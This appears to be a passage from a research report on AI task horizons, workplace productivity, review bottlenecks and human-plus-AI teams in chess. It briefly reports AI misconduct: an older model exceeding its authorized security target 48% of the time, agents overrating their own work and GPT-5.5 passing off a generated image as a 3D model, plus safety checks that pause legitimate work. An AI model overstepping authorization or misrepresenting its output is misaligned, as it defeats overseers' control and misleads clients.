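| 99% | 14 minutes | 35 minutes | 3 minutes |

With a constant failure rate, completing week-long tasks 99% of the time would require a horizon of about 2,760 hours, well over a year of full-time work. Reaching that from 40 hours would take 6.1 doublings, or 22 months at the current pace. If the success rate instead fell with task length as steeply as GPT-5's does, it would take 29 months. People don't succeed at every week-long project either, so the relevant standard may be lower than 99%.

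The evidence for a constant failure rate is weak. On METR's tasks, success falls as tasks get longer, and the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, as the formula predicts. But any curve that keeps its shape over time would predict the same.

GPT-5's results fit the formula poorly. A constant rate would give it a horizon of 44 minutes at 80% success, but its estimated horizon is 25 minutes. This gap depends on the choice of curve. METR found that other reasonable curves can as much as double recent models' horizons at 80% success and lower their horizons at 50% by up to 35%. Changes that large would put GPT-5 above the prediction.

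Repeated attempts at the same tasks raise a stronger objection. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts at about a third, failed in all six at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task carried the same hourly risk of failure, all six attempts would have the same result on only about one task in twenty. Most of GPT-5's failures therefore came from particular tasks it couldn't do rather than from occasional slips.

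How well task length predicts difficulty for AI also varies. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, although a constant failure rate per minute would make the risk of failure roughly 15 times higher for the longer tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. On the Remote Labor Index, success rates don't fall as jobs get longer. In mid-2026, AI still couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but it could finish in minutes some programming jobs that take a person hours.

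Retrying therefore helps less than Demirer and colleagues' model assumes. Even with unlimited attempts and a perfect check of each result, GPT-5 would have completed only about two thirds of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours. But a firm that knows which tasks the AI always gets right can automate them safely, even if the AI's average success rate is low.

### Vague requests, learning and judgment

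Much of an employee's work is finding out what someone actually wants. In November 2026, Hong tried six models on real work from the research group Epoch AI (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the group's standard for employees, not even the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities.

AI has improved at handling gaps in instructions. In its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI says the model is better than earlier ones at filling in routine details, asking questions when the answer could change the result, and remembering the original request when a user adds to it. OpenAI gives examples but no success rate.

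Learning is harder to assess because it happens over very different lengths of time. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently AI learns to act in unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, while OpenAI's previous model scored 7.8%. Two changed settings may account for part of the jump. Still, AI went from almost entirely lacking this skill to about human level in one model generation.

An employee also learns over months which customers pay late and why the last repair failed. Earlier models lost such details when they compressed long sessions into summaries. GPT-6 Astra can keep notes and search its earlier work, which should help it remember facts. It's less clear whether notes can replace the judgment people gain from practice, since none of these tests measures an AI system over months of work at one firm.

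AI is still clearly weak at judging results. The Center for AI Safety found that AI agents were too optimistic about their own freelance work. Having a second agent criticize each result improved the work, but AI critics have the same difficulty operating professional software as the agents they judge. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture of a bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model itself was crude and misshapen. A judge would have had to open the model to notice the problem.

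The center also built an AI judge and adjusted it until it passed earlier models at the same rate as human evaluators did. The judge then greatly overrated newer models.

| Model | Projects human evaluators accepted | Projects the AI judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

More than half of the judge's approvals were wrong, even if it approved every project that people approved. A firm that used it for the final check in an AI chain would send clients mostly bad work. But the judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a firm choose between AI systems even before it can safely approve their output.

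Similar problems appear in research. METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### People and physical work

Dealing with people is the skill that tests measure least. In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, AI receives a request and returns a finished product. It never has to calm an angry client or get two departments to agree, so a good score doesn't show whether it can. METR notes that most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that a computer can't score. Trials in which AI runs a small business come closer to testing how it deals with people.

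All of these tests also take place on a computer. An AI system that passed them all could design a kitchen but not install it. McCluskey's forecast of capable robots by about 2030 is uncertain partly because physical mistakes do more harm than software mistakes. A programming agent can discard ten failed attempts and start again, but a robot that drops a patient can't undo the injury.

How much AI's lack of physical skills limits an organization depends on what it sells. A software company could replace almost all its staff without robots, since it can rent an office and hire an electrician when it needs one, but a hospital or a builder could not.

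### Ability, permission and trust

People may keep a task because AI can't do it, or because nobody allows AI to do it alone. Computer security is an example of the second case. Without its safeguards, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The version OpenAI released in September 2026 refuses to write such attacks, even for many people who want to test their own defenses. OpenAI also runs safety checks that can pause legitimate work until a person reviews it.

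How far a firm trusts an AI model depends partly on evidence of how the model behaves. In a test with a difficult or impossible security task, OpenAI's previous model went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time when it ran without safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A firm might reasonably have required a person to supervise the older model even on tasks it could do well.

One way to tell whether a task still needs a person because AI lacks a skill is to ask whether a more capable model would remove that need. If a manager approves every payment an AI system proposes and never changes one, better AI won't remove the need for the manager's approval. The firm could drop the approval step in a day, or a law could preserve it for decades. Forecasts based on AI's abilities can therefore predict the end of a human task too early or too late.

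### Do lagging skills improve as fast as leading ones?

The fastest progress has been on work that a computer can check. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best score when the test launched in July 2025 was about 5%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Over roughly the same period, METR's horizon grew from 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5 to about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra. If the old and new task sets are comparable, the horizon doubled about every 3.7 months.

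Progress may be slower on skills whose results are hard to check, because developers train AI by rewarding successful attempts. This works well when software can immediately tell whether an answer is right. It works less well for choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define and may take years to confirm.

The record for such work is too short to settle the question. METR did not add tasks that require judgment until November 2026. The Remote Labor Index comes closest to a record of messy work, and its best score rose more than sixfold in under eight months, though from a very low start. According to Naam, the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80% success at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than expected from benchmark trends. But four months is a short time, and staff may have given AI harder work as it improved.

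For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 ratings by experienced workers. They found that AI was improving broadly and continuously, with little sign of abrupt jumps in narrow areas. But the study's more than 6,000 tasks were all text-based work that language models could plausibly do, so it left out many of the tasks most likely to be weakest links, such as operating design software or repairing a machine.

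Even if AI improved at every skill equally fast, its weakest skills would lag for years. METR measures AI's time horizon, the length of task (by how long it takes a person) that AI can complete half the time. It has found similar exponential trends in several fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Suppose AI's horizon is a 40-hour week for programming but only 24 minutes, 100 times shorter, for some other essential task. If both double every 3.6 months, the shorter one will take two years to reach a week. If it doubles only every seven months, as METR's software horizon did on average between 2019 and 2025, it will take almost four years, and the programming horizon will have grown much longer by then.

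## Do gains on single tasks become gains for whole firms?

AI makes people faster at many tasks, but few firms have reported large gains overall. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) notes that most studies of single tasks find productivity gains of 15% to 50%. Yet when Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives for *Firm Data on AI*, about nine in ten saw no effect on their own firm's productivity over the previous three years. Weakest-link production predicts such a gap, but it could also arise because firms use AI very little or measure its benefits badly, or because the task studies overstate the gains.

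### What studies of single tasks measured

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company as it gradually introduced an AI assistant. According to Imas's review *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the assistant helped agents resolve about 15% more issues per hour. Less experienced agents gained 30% to 35%, while the most skilled gained very little and sometimes did slightly worse work. The assistant is now several generations old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

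The researchers couldn't see what the company did with the time it saved. *Brynjolfsson, Li & Raymond — Generative AI at Work* (2026) quotes them acknowledging that they had no data on wages, total demand for labor or the skills of new hires. If agents resolve 15% more issues per hour, they need 13% fewer hours to resolve the same number. If support made up a tenth of the company's costs, that would cut total costs by at most 1.3%.

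AI at first seemed to slow experienced programmers down. In METR's first trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and could use AI on a randomly chosen subset of those tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025 (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and by 4% for the others. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One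 avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but two with it. The trial therefore suggests that AI no longer slowed these developers down, but we can't tell from it how much faster AI made them.

A third experiment tested whether AI can stand in for a colleague. For *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues randomly assigned 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one commercial specialist and one from research and development. Participants spent a day working on real product problems from their own business units. People working alone with AI produced proposals about as good as those of pairs without it. The paper first came out in March 2025, so one person with current AI might do better.

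Based on this result, Procter & Gamble could get twice as many proposals from the same staff. But AI mainly improved the ideas, and human judgment remained useful for choosing among them. The company would still have to test, manufacture and sell the products. If it can launch only five products a year, it would have better proposals to choose from but would not launch more products.

### From a faster task to a faster process

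How much a faster task speeds up a whole process depends on how much of the total time that task used to take. If AI makes a share p of the work g times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/g)

Suppose some steps take 40% of a process's total time, and AI makes them ten times faster. Those steps now take 4% of the original time and the rest still takes 60%, so the whole process takes 64% as long and is about 1.56 times faster. Even if AI did its steps instantly, the process would be only 1.67 times faster. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law.

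| Share of the work AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 times | 1.37 times | 1.43 times |
| 40% | 1.25 times | 1.56 times | 1.67 times |
| 80% | 1.67 times | 3.57 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 1.90 times | 6.90 times | 20 times |

Making 80% of the work twice as fast saves as much time as making 40% of it instant, so firms can gain more from using AI moderately well across most of a process than from using it very well in one part.

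Writing and testing code takes up about 25% to 35% of software development time, according to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026). The rest goes to reviewing code, working out what users need, fixing faults, meetings and documentation. If writing and testing take 30% of the time and become ten times faster, development as a whole becomes 1.37 times faster. But if the extra code makes everything else take 20% longer, development becomes only 1.15 times faster, and if it makes everything else take 39% longer, there is no gain.

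The formula also assumes that people can use the time they save on one step to work on the others. Suppose a firm's programmers write 10 changes a week and a separate group of reviewers can check up to 12. If AI doubles the programmers' output to 20, the firm completes only 20% more changes, and the backlog of unreviewed changes grows by eight a week.

### Where the delay went in software

The clearest measured case comes from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests they completed each month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, usually reviewed by colleagues before it joins the main code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, tracked 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests from before most of the developers used AI until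 April 2026.

The company came close to its target in the tenth month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept growing with experience. The researchers compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed, and attributed an increase of about 1.5 times to AI. The extra pull requests were larger than before, and longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the increase. The gains were large in newer parts of the code but barely visible in the oldest parts.

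The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, so people could no longer examine everything as closely. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company relieved its bottleneck partly by having people check less. The share of changes it had to undo or repair didn't rise, perhaps because much of the earlier checking had been unnecessary, or perhaps because the faults will take longer to appear.

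The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard its gains as closer to an upper bound than an average. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, which makes the exact effect uncertain.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* also reports 2025 data from the software company Faros AI that show the same pattern. Among more than 10,000 developers, teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and 98% more pull requests, but the average pull request was 154% larger and reviews took 91% longer. The increases in number and size together imply that reviewers faced about five times as much code for only 21% more completed tasks.

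AI can review code too, but this may not relieve human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 reviewers, 82% of whom had used AI to help. The results don't support the idea that AI review makes it easy to handle so many changes. This evidence is weak, because people with the longest queues may be the most likely to use AI. Approval is also a common bottleneck outside software. In a survey of 1,333 senior leaders by the consulting company TCS, only 10% of enterprises let AI agents carry out decisions without human approval, according to Gadgets Magazine's *Executives Like AI's Productivity Boost, but Few Trust It to Act* (2026).

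Demirer, Musolff and Yang used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to track output from lines of code to finished software. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, to agents that work on their own.

| Measure of output | Output with all three kinds of AI tool, relative to no AI |
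|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues estimate from these figures that the elasticity of substitution between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next is 0.25. This is lower than most economy-wide estimates, as one might expect for the tasks behind a single product. At this elasticity, if AI did unlimited amounts of the tasks that account for half of a product's costs, the same people would produce only about 26% more.

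Part of the decline in the table may come from how output is measured. AI often uses more lines than a person would to do the same thing, so 17.3 times as many lines doesn't mean 17.3 times as much useful code. The drop from pull requests to releases is harder to explain this way, although developers may be putting more changes into each release. If we estimate an elasticity from these numbers, we attribute all of the decline to bottlenecks, so the estimate is probably somewhat too low.

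Even the extra releases may add little value. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of the four app marketplaces they studied. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise, and a larger share of them had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or good ones may need longer to find customers. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses, where results could differ.

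### Finding where AI helps

Firms may also miss gains because they don't know which tasks to give to AI. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning call this the mapping problem and test its importance in a randomized trial with 515 fast-growing startups.

All the startups received access to leading AI models, usage credits and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. The treatment group also studied cases of firms that had reorganized their work around AI, while the control group attended workshops on general business skills. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from knowing where to use AI rather than from having access to it.

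Firms in the treatment group found 44% more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Their demand for outside capital was 39.5% lower, but their demand for labor didn't change. One startup used AI to classify work, check that it met regulations and set prices for bids. It went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week program without hiring technical staff.

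Unlike in the GitHub study, the gain here was much larger for the firm than for its tasks. The firms may have used AI to remove their worst bottlenecks. A few startups may also have done extremely well, since the largest revenue gains were at or above the 90th percentile. In an extreme case, 90 out of 100 firms might earn $1,000 with or without the case studies, while the other ten earn $20,000 without them and $46,000 with them. Average revenue would then be 1.9 times as high with the case studies, even though most firms gained nothing.

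The trial is strong evidence that better choices about where to use AI can raise a firm's output, even when the AI stays the same. It is weaker evidence about large firms. A startup can change its product and reassign its whole staff in a week, while a bank may need months to change how it approves a loan. Young firms also start from low revenue, so one new customer can double it.

### The productivity J-curve

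A new technology may reduce an established firm's productivity before raising it. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described this pattern, the productivity J-curve, for technologies with many uses. Firms must first spend time on new processes, training and software. Official figures count this effort as a cost but mostly leave out the value of what it creates.

Suppose 100 people produce $10 million worth of goods a year. Ten of them then spend a year redesigning the firm's work around AI, so output falls to $9 million and measured productivity falls by 10%. The next year all 100 return to production, and the redesign makes each of them 15% more productive than before. Output rises to $11.5 million. Measured productivity rises by 28% that year, although the lasting gain is 15%. If the accounts had valued the redesign at the $1 million of output it displaced, measured productivity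 would not have fallen during the redesign.

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, found signs of a J-curve in US Census Bureau data on tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses, which the bureau asked about their AI use in 2017 and 2021. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity at first. Another method put the loss at about 44% for plants on the verge of adopting AI, though the researchers don't consider this typical of better-prepared firms.

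These losses reflected real disruption, not just an accounting effect. Plants that used AI accumulated more unfinished goods, bought more robots and shed workers in the short run. Older plants lost the most productivity, and about half of their loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well. A factory might, for example, stop its daily checks on delays before it has a reliable AI system to predict them.

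Early adopters later grew faster on average. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labor productivity between 2017 and 2021. But this comparison includes only businesses that survived, so it leaves out the businesses that fared worst after adopting AI. The data also come from factories and mostly predate generative AI. A law firm that subscribes to a chatbot has no production line to disrupt, so its initial losses should be smaller unless it redesigns its work more deeply.

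AI investment by a broader range of firms also seems to have taken years to pay off. An earlier study by Tania Babina and colleagues, with data to 2018, found that firms that hired more AI specialists grew faster but didn't become more productive. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) finds a link with productivity in more recent years. Between 2018 and 2024, firms whose share of AI workers grew by one standard deviation more than average had 6.2 percentage points more growth in sales per worker (Long, *Fact of the Week*, 2026), or about one extra point a year.

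Babina and colleagues trace these gains to organization capital, the lasting knowledge a firm builds about how to do its work. For instance, an engineer might build a system for predicting late deliveries that the firm can keep using and improving. Judging by job descriptions, 58% of AI jobs build organization capital, compared with 31% of other jobs. Babina writes in *Understanding Firms’ AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that the gains were especially large at firms that began with little organization capital.

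The delay fits a J-curve, but AI also improved greatly after 2018, which could produce the same pattern. Better-run firms may also hire more AI specialists and become more productive for other reasons, although the results hold when the researchers account for earlier productivity trends. The study counts people with AI skills, so its results may not apply to firms that only buy an AI subscription.

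### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI*, the broadest survey of firms in 2026, covers the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 69% of firms were using AI. Yet over 90% of executives reported no effect on employment in the past three years, and 89% reported no effect on sales per employee. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

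A smaller survey, also from around the end of 2025, found somewhat larger effects. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked 734 finance executives how AI had changed their firm's revenue and headcount. Their answers imply that AI raised revenue per worker by 0.6% in 2025 and that executives expected a gain of 1.8% in 2026. The answers also imply that AI would reduce total US employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, or about 500,000 jobs, with most of the losses at large firms.

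When asked directly about output per worker, the same executives reported larger gains than their answers on revenue and headcount implied. The gains they reported for 2025 were close to those implied for 2026, so Baslandze and colleagues suggest that the benefits take time to reach revenue. But the 2026 figures are forecasts, and executives may be too optimistic.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a McKinsey survey from August 2026, gives some reason for caution. In it, 80% of respondents say AI has improved their own productivity, but only 37% attribute any of their organization's operating profit to it, about the same share as a year earlier. The share who had expected AI to reduce their workforce over the past year was about twice the share who then reported a reduction.

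Estimates that don't rely on executives' opinions are sometimes higher. Imas describes a study of more than 12,000 European firms between 2019 and 2024. It estimated that adopting AI raised labor productivity by 4% on average, without reducing employment. Firms that spent more on training gained more.

### Why do firms gain less than their tasks do?

Exaggerated task results can explain only part of the gap. METR's first trial showed that people can think AI is speeding them up when it's slowing them down, so the 80% in McKinsey's survey may be unreliable. But mistaken impressions can't explain the gains in the customer-support study, which counted the issues agents resolved, or in the startup trial, which found higher revenue.

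Light use alone may explain why most firms have seen little gain from AI. Executives surveyed in *Firm Data on AI* used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Large firms in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues typically planned to spend only $258 per employee on AI in 2026. According to Imas, Alexander Bick and colleagues estimated in 2024, from workers' own reports, that AI saved about 1.4% of all working hours. Even if workers had used all of that time to produce more, output would have risen by only about 1.4%.

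Light use of AI can't explain the results at firms where AI does much of the work. At the company that set out to double its pull requests, AI wrote about 90% of them by April 2026, and the main constraint was review. The GitHub study compares people who had adopted AI tools with people who hadn't, yet much of the gain still disappeared between writing code and releasing it. Bottlenecks are therefore the best-supported explanation in software, though there is much less evidence for them in other industries.

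Poor measurement could also hide real gains, particularly when all the firms in an industry adopt AI together. If every translation agency doubled the pages each worker produces and competition halved the price per page, revenue per worker wouldn't change. Customers would get the entire benefit, and it wouldn't show up in surveys that compare revenue with headcount. A single startup that adopts AI before its rivals, however, can keep much of the benefit as revenue. But poor measurement doesn't explain why total use of new apps didn't rise.

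These explanations lead to different forecasts. Light use can end quickly. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests written by AI rose from almost none to about 90% in roughly a year. Bottlenecks last until AI can do the remaining tasks or the firm drops them, as that company partly did with human review. The mapping problem depends more on managers than on AI. The startup trial shows that firms with the same AI can get very different results, so most existing firms probably achieve much less than they could with the AI they already have.

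## How long do human-plus-AI teams stay ahead of AI alone?

In chess, people could still improve a computer's play eight years, and perhaps twenty, after a computer first beat the world champion. A human-plus-AI team can therefore stay ahead long after AI alone has overtaken people alone. But in experiments on other kinds of work, when AI alone did better than people alone, adding a person made the results worse on average.

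### From opponent to partner

In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Garry Kasparov describes how computers caught up with human players. In 1985 he played 32 chess computers at once and won every game. In 1996 he narrowly beat Deep Blue, IBM's chess supercomputer, but in 1997, as world champion, he lost the rematch. The computers' lead was small at first. In 2003 he drew matches against two programs running on commercially available servers. By 2010, he wrote, a $50 program for a home PC would beat most grandmasters, the highest rank of chess player.

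In 1998 Garry Kasparov tried playing with a computer instead of against one. He played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match of what they called advanced chess. Each had a PC with a chess program and a database of several million games. The players chose the plans and used the computers to check them for tactical mistakes. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid chess without computers, but this match ended in a 3–3 draw. According to Kasparov, the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

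In 2005, a "freestyle" chess tournament let people and computers enter in any combination. Teams of people and computers dominated even the strongest computers. A strong player with a fairly weak laptop could easily beat Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. Managing the programs had become the most valuable human skill, ahead of playing chess well. Two American amateurs with three computers won the tournament, beating grandmasters who had better hardware. The amateurs were good at deciding which positions their computers should examine deeply, and Kasparov credits their victory to this better process.

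Even that role shrank. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the person in a centaur, or human-plus-AI chess team, mostly chose which program to follow when several disagreed. Chess programs then became so strong that this no longer helped. Choosing between programs became useful again once they worked on different principles, but by then a program could do the choosing. Researchers combined up to ten AI systems with different strategies into a program that switched to another strategy when one failed. It played better than AlphaZero, the DeepMind program it was based on.

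It's hard to tell when humans stopped contributing in freestyle chess because there were few tournaments. Ozymandias (2019), a member of a centaur chess forum, lists only three sponsored events worth mentioning in the previous decade, in 2010, 2014 and 2017. In the 2014 event, the winner scored 20.5 points from 29 games and the runner-up 19.5, so entrants still differed in strength (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). But entrants could let a program play alone in any round, so we can't tell from the final standings how much the people added.

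### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess has a longer record. Players in the world championship of the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) may use chess engines and have 50 days for every ten moves, so they have plenty of time to improve on the engine's suggestions.

ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final* list every result of those finals. Nickel (2015), in *Correspondence Chess*, gives the number of draws in the 27th final, and Edwards (2023), in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, reprints the results of the 32nd. Tani (2025, 2026), a federation official, covers the two latest finals in the annual *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*.

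| Final | Started | Finished games | Draws | Games with a winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24th | 2009 | 136 | 101 (74%) | 35 |
| 27th | 2011 | 136 | 120 (88%) | 16 |
| 29th | 2015 | 136 | 123 (90%) | 13 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 136 | 119 (88%) | 17 |
| 33rd | 2022 | 136 | 126 (93%) | 10 |
| 34th | 2024 | about 57 by August 2026 | all | 0 |

Many of the later wins had little to do with better chess. In the 32nd final, one player, Steffen Bock, lost 13 of his 16 games. Of the 120 games between the other players, 116 were draws. In the 33rd, all ten wins followed the sudden death of Aleksandr Dronov, a former world champion. The ten players who received those wins had drawn all their other games, so they shared the title. The federation then struggled to fill the 34th final and started it with 15 players instead of 17.

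### What the last human champions added

Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final, argues that people still contribute. His best example is a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. On move 12 Edwards played a bishop move that seemed to lose a piece. Engines rejected it even after days of analysis. But when Edwards started them from the position four moves later, where White gives up the bishop, they showed that White was winning. Edwards had written a book about this kind of sacrifice, so he knew where to look. Lobanov, who had played the opening often, saw the danger too late.

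Edwards also describes choosing openings that suit a person working with an engine. If the pawns are locked, a player can spend dozens of moves regrouping the other pieces, and the benefit may come further ahead than an engine can calculate. The person proposes a plan and uses the engine to test it. Edwards calls it a "fantasy" that someone running an engine on a laptop could draw with the top correspondence players, and invites anyone who believes it to prove it.

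Edwards was less confident in another 2023 article, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. He wrote that the wins that came from human ideas date from before engines adopted neural networks, which learn to judge positions from examples. He thought that long maneuvers with locked pawns might be people's main remaining hope. In the 32nd final he tried one against Sergey Osipov, taking 37 moves to force a black pawn step by step to b5. He believed he could force it one square further, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules would then have allowed a draw. He tried another plan, and the game ended in a draw after 119 moves.

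Edwards, that year's world champion, won only two games in that final. One came from a clerical error, and the other was against Bock. Neither was a clear case of a human idea beating a well-prepared opponent. The 2017 game is better evidence, since both players had engines and only one found the winning idea. It suggests people could still add something in slow chess twenty years after Deep Blue's victory.

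### Why draws make a human contribution hard to see

Planned Obsolescence treats chess as a field in which a person can only make the engine worse. The run of draws fits that view, but it would also fit if people still helped a little. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a serious mistake, so once an engine rarely makes one, even a better opponent can hardly ever beat it.

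A team that beat an engine playing alone once in every hundred games and drew the rest would be better than the engine, but would score only 50.5% against it. If it played 16 games in a final, it would have a 15% chance of winning at least one. Observers would need about 300 games to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one win, and the 136 games of the 33rd final took almost three years.

The finals also include no engines playing alone, so a draw between two people with engines could mean that neither person added anything or that both added the same amount. Even a win may come from better hardware. Edwards ran two servers that together evaluated nearly 100 million positions a second. He blames the Russian team's poor result in the Correspondence Chess Olympiad mainly on sanctions that kept its players from getting powerful computers.

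More detailed scoring might reveal small differences between players. In 2015 Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster, proposed giving three quarters of a point to a player who gains a lasting advantage that falls just short of checkmate, such as an extra bishop against a bare king. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that by late 2025 about 98% of games in many tournaments were draws. In November 2025 Nickel started a 78-game tournament with a similar system, in which an equal draw counts as 2–2 and a draw with a material advantage as 3–1. The results could show which players came closer to winning, but not whether the person or the computer deserves the credit.

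Engine testers have the same difficulty, because two good engines almost always draw from the normal starting position. A participant in *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, explains that a leading engine championship therefore starts games from positions chosen to give one side about an even chance of winning. Each engine plays both sides, so a small difference in strength can change the result. Organizers could test human-plus-engine teams in the same way, by giving a team and an engine alone the same positions to play.

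Another participant in that discussion argues that the few remaining losses come from people who ignore good advice. In a recent qualifying game, a player lost after making a move that even a weak engine flags as a blunder. This is one anonymous commenter's reading of one game, but it shows how a person can make a team worse. The person needs good ideas and must also know when to accept the engine's move.

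### Experiments with people, AI and both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each reported how well people did alone, how well AI did alone and how well they did together. The experiments gave 370 comparisons of performance, in tasks ranging from classifying images to writing code.

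Hedges' g measures the difference between two groups in, roughly, standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, an organization would have done better to give the work entirely to whichever was stronger.

| Comparison with the better of people or AI alone | Effect of working together (g) |
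|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing from a set of options | −0.27 |
| Creating something | +0.19 |

The result for creative tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and isn't statistically different from zero, but it is significantly better than the result for decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creating something leaves more room to divide the work. A person might supply the idea for an image or a report and leave the routine details to AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had the final say.

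Two tasks from one of these experiments show why giving humans the final say can do harm. The AI was right 73% of the time on both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A person who sees the AI's answer can improve on it only by recognizing when it is wrong. Let a be the AI's accuracy and h the person's, and suppose their mistakes are independent. When exactly one of them is right, the AI is the one that is right in a share of cases equal to

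a(1−h) / (a(1−h) + h(1−a))

When exactly one of the person and the AI was right about a hotel review, it was the AI 69% of the time. The team's overall accuracy implies that people picked the right answer in only about 60% of these cases, so they would have done better to accept every AI answer. In the same kind of cases with the birds, people would have been right 61% of the time by always trusting their own answer, but they picked correctly about 86% of the time. They were better at this task, which is probably why they were also better at judging the AI's answers.

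As AI improves, a person can add less and has to judge the AI's answers more accurately to add anything. The next table applies the same formula to a person who is right 81% of the time.

| AI's accuracy | Most the person could add | How often the person must pick the right answer when only one is right |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 15.4 points | 50% |
| 90% | 8.1 points | 68% |
| 95% | 4.1 points | 82% |
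| 99% | 0.8 points | 96% |

In reality, cases that are hard for AI are often hard for people too, so the person could usually add less than this.

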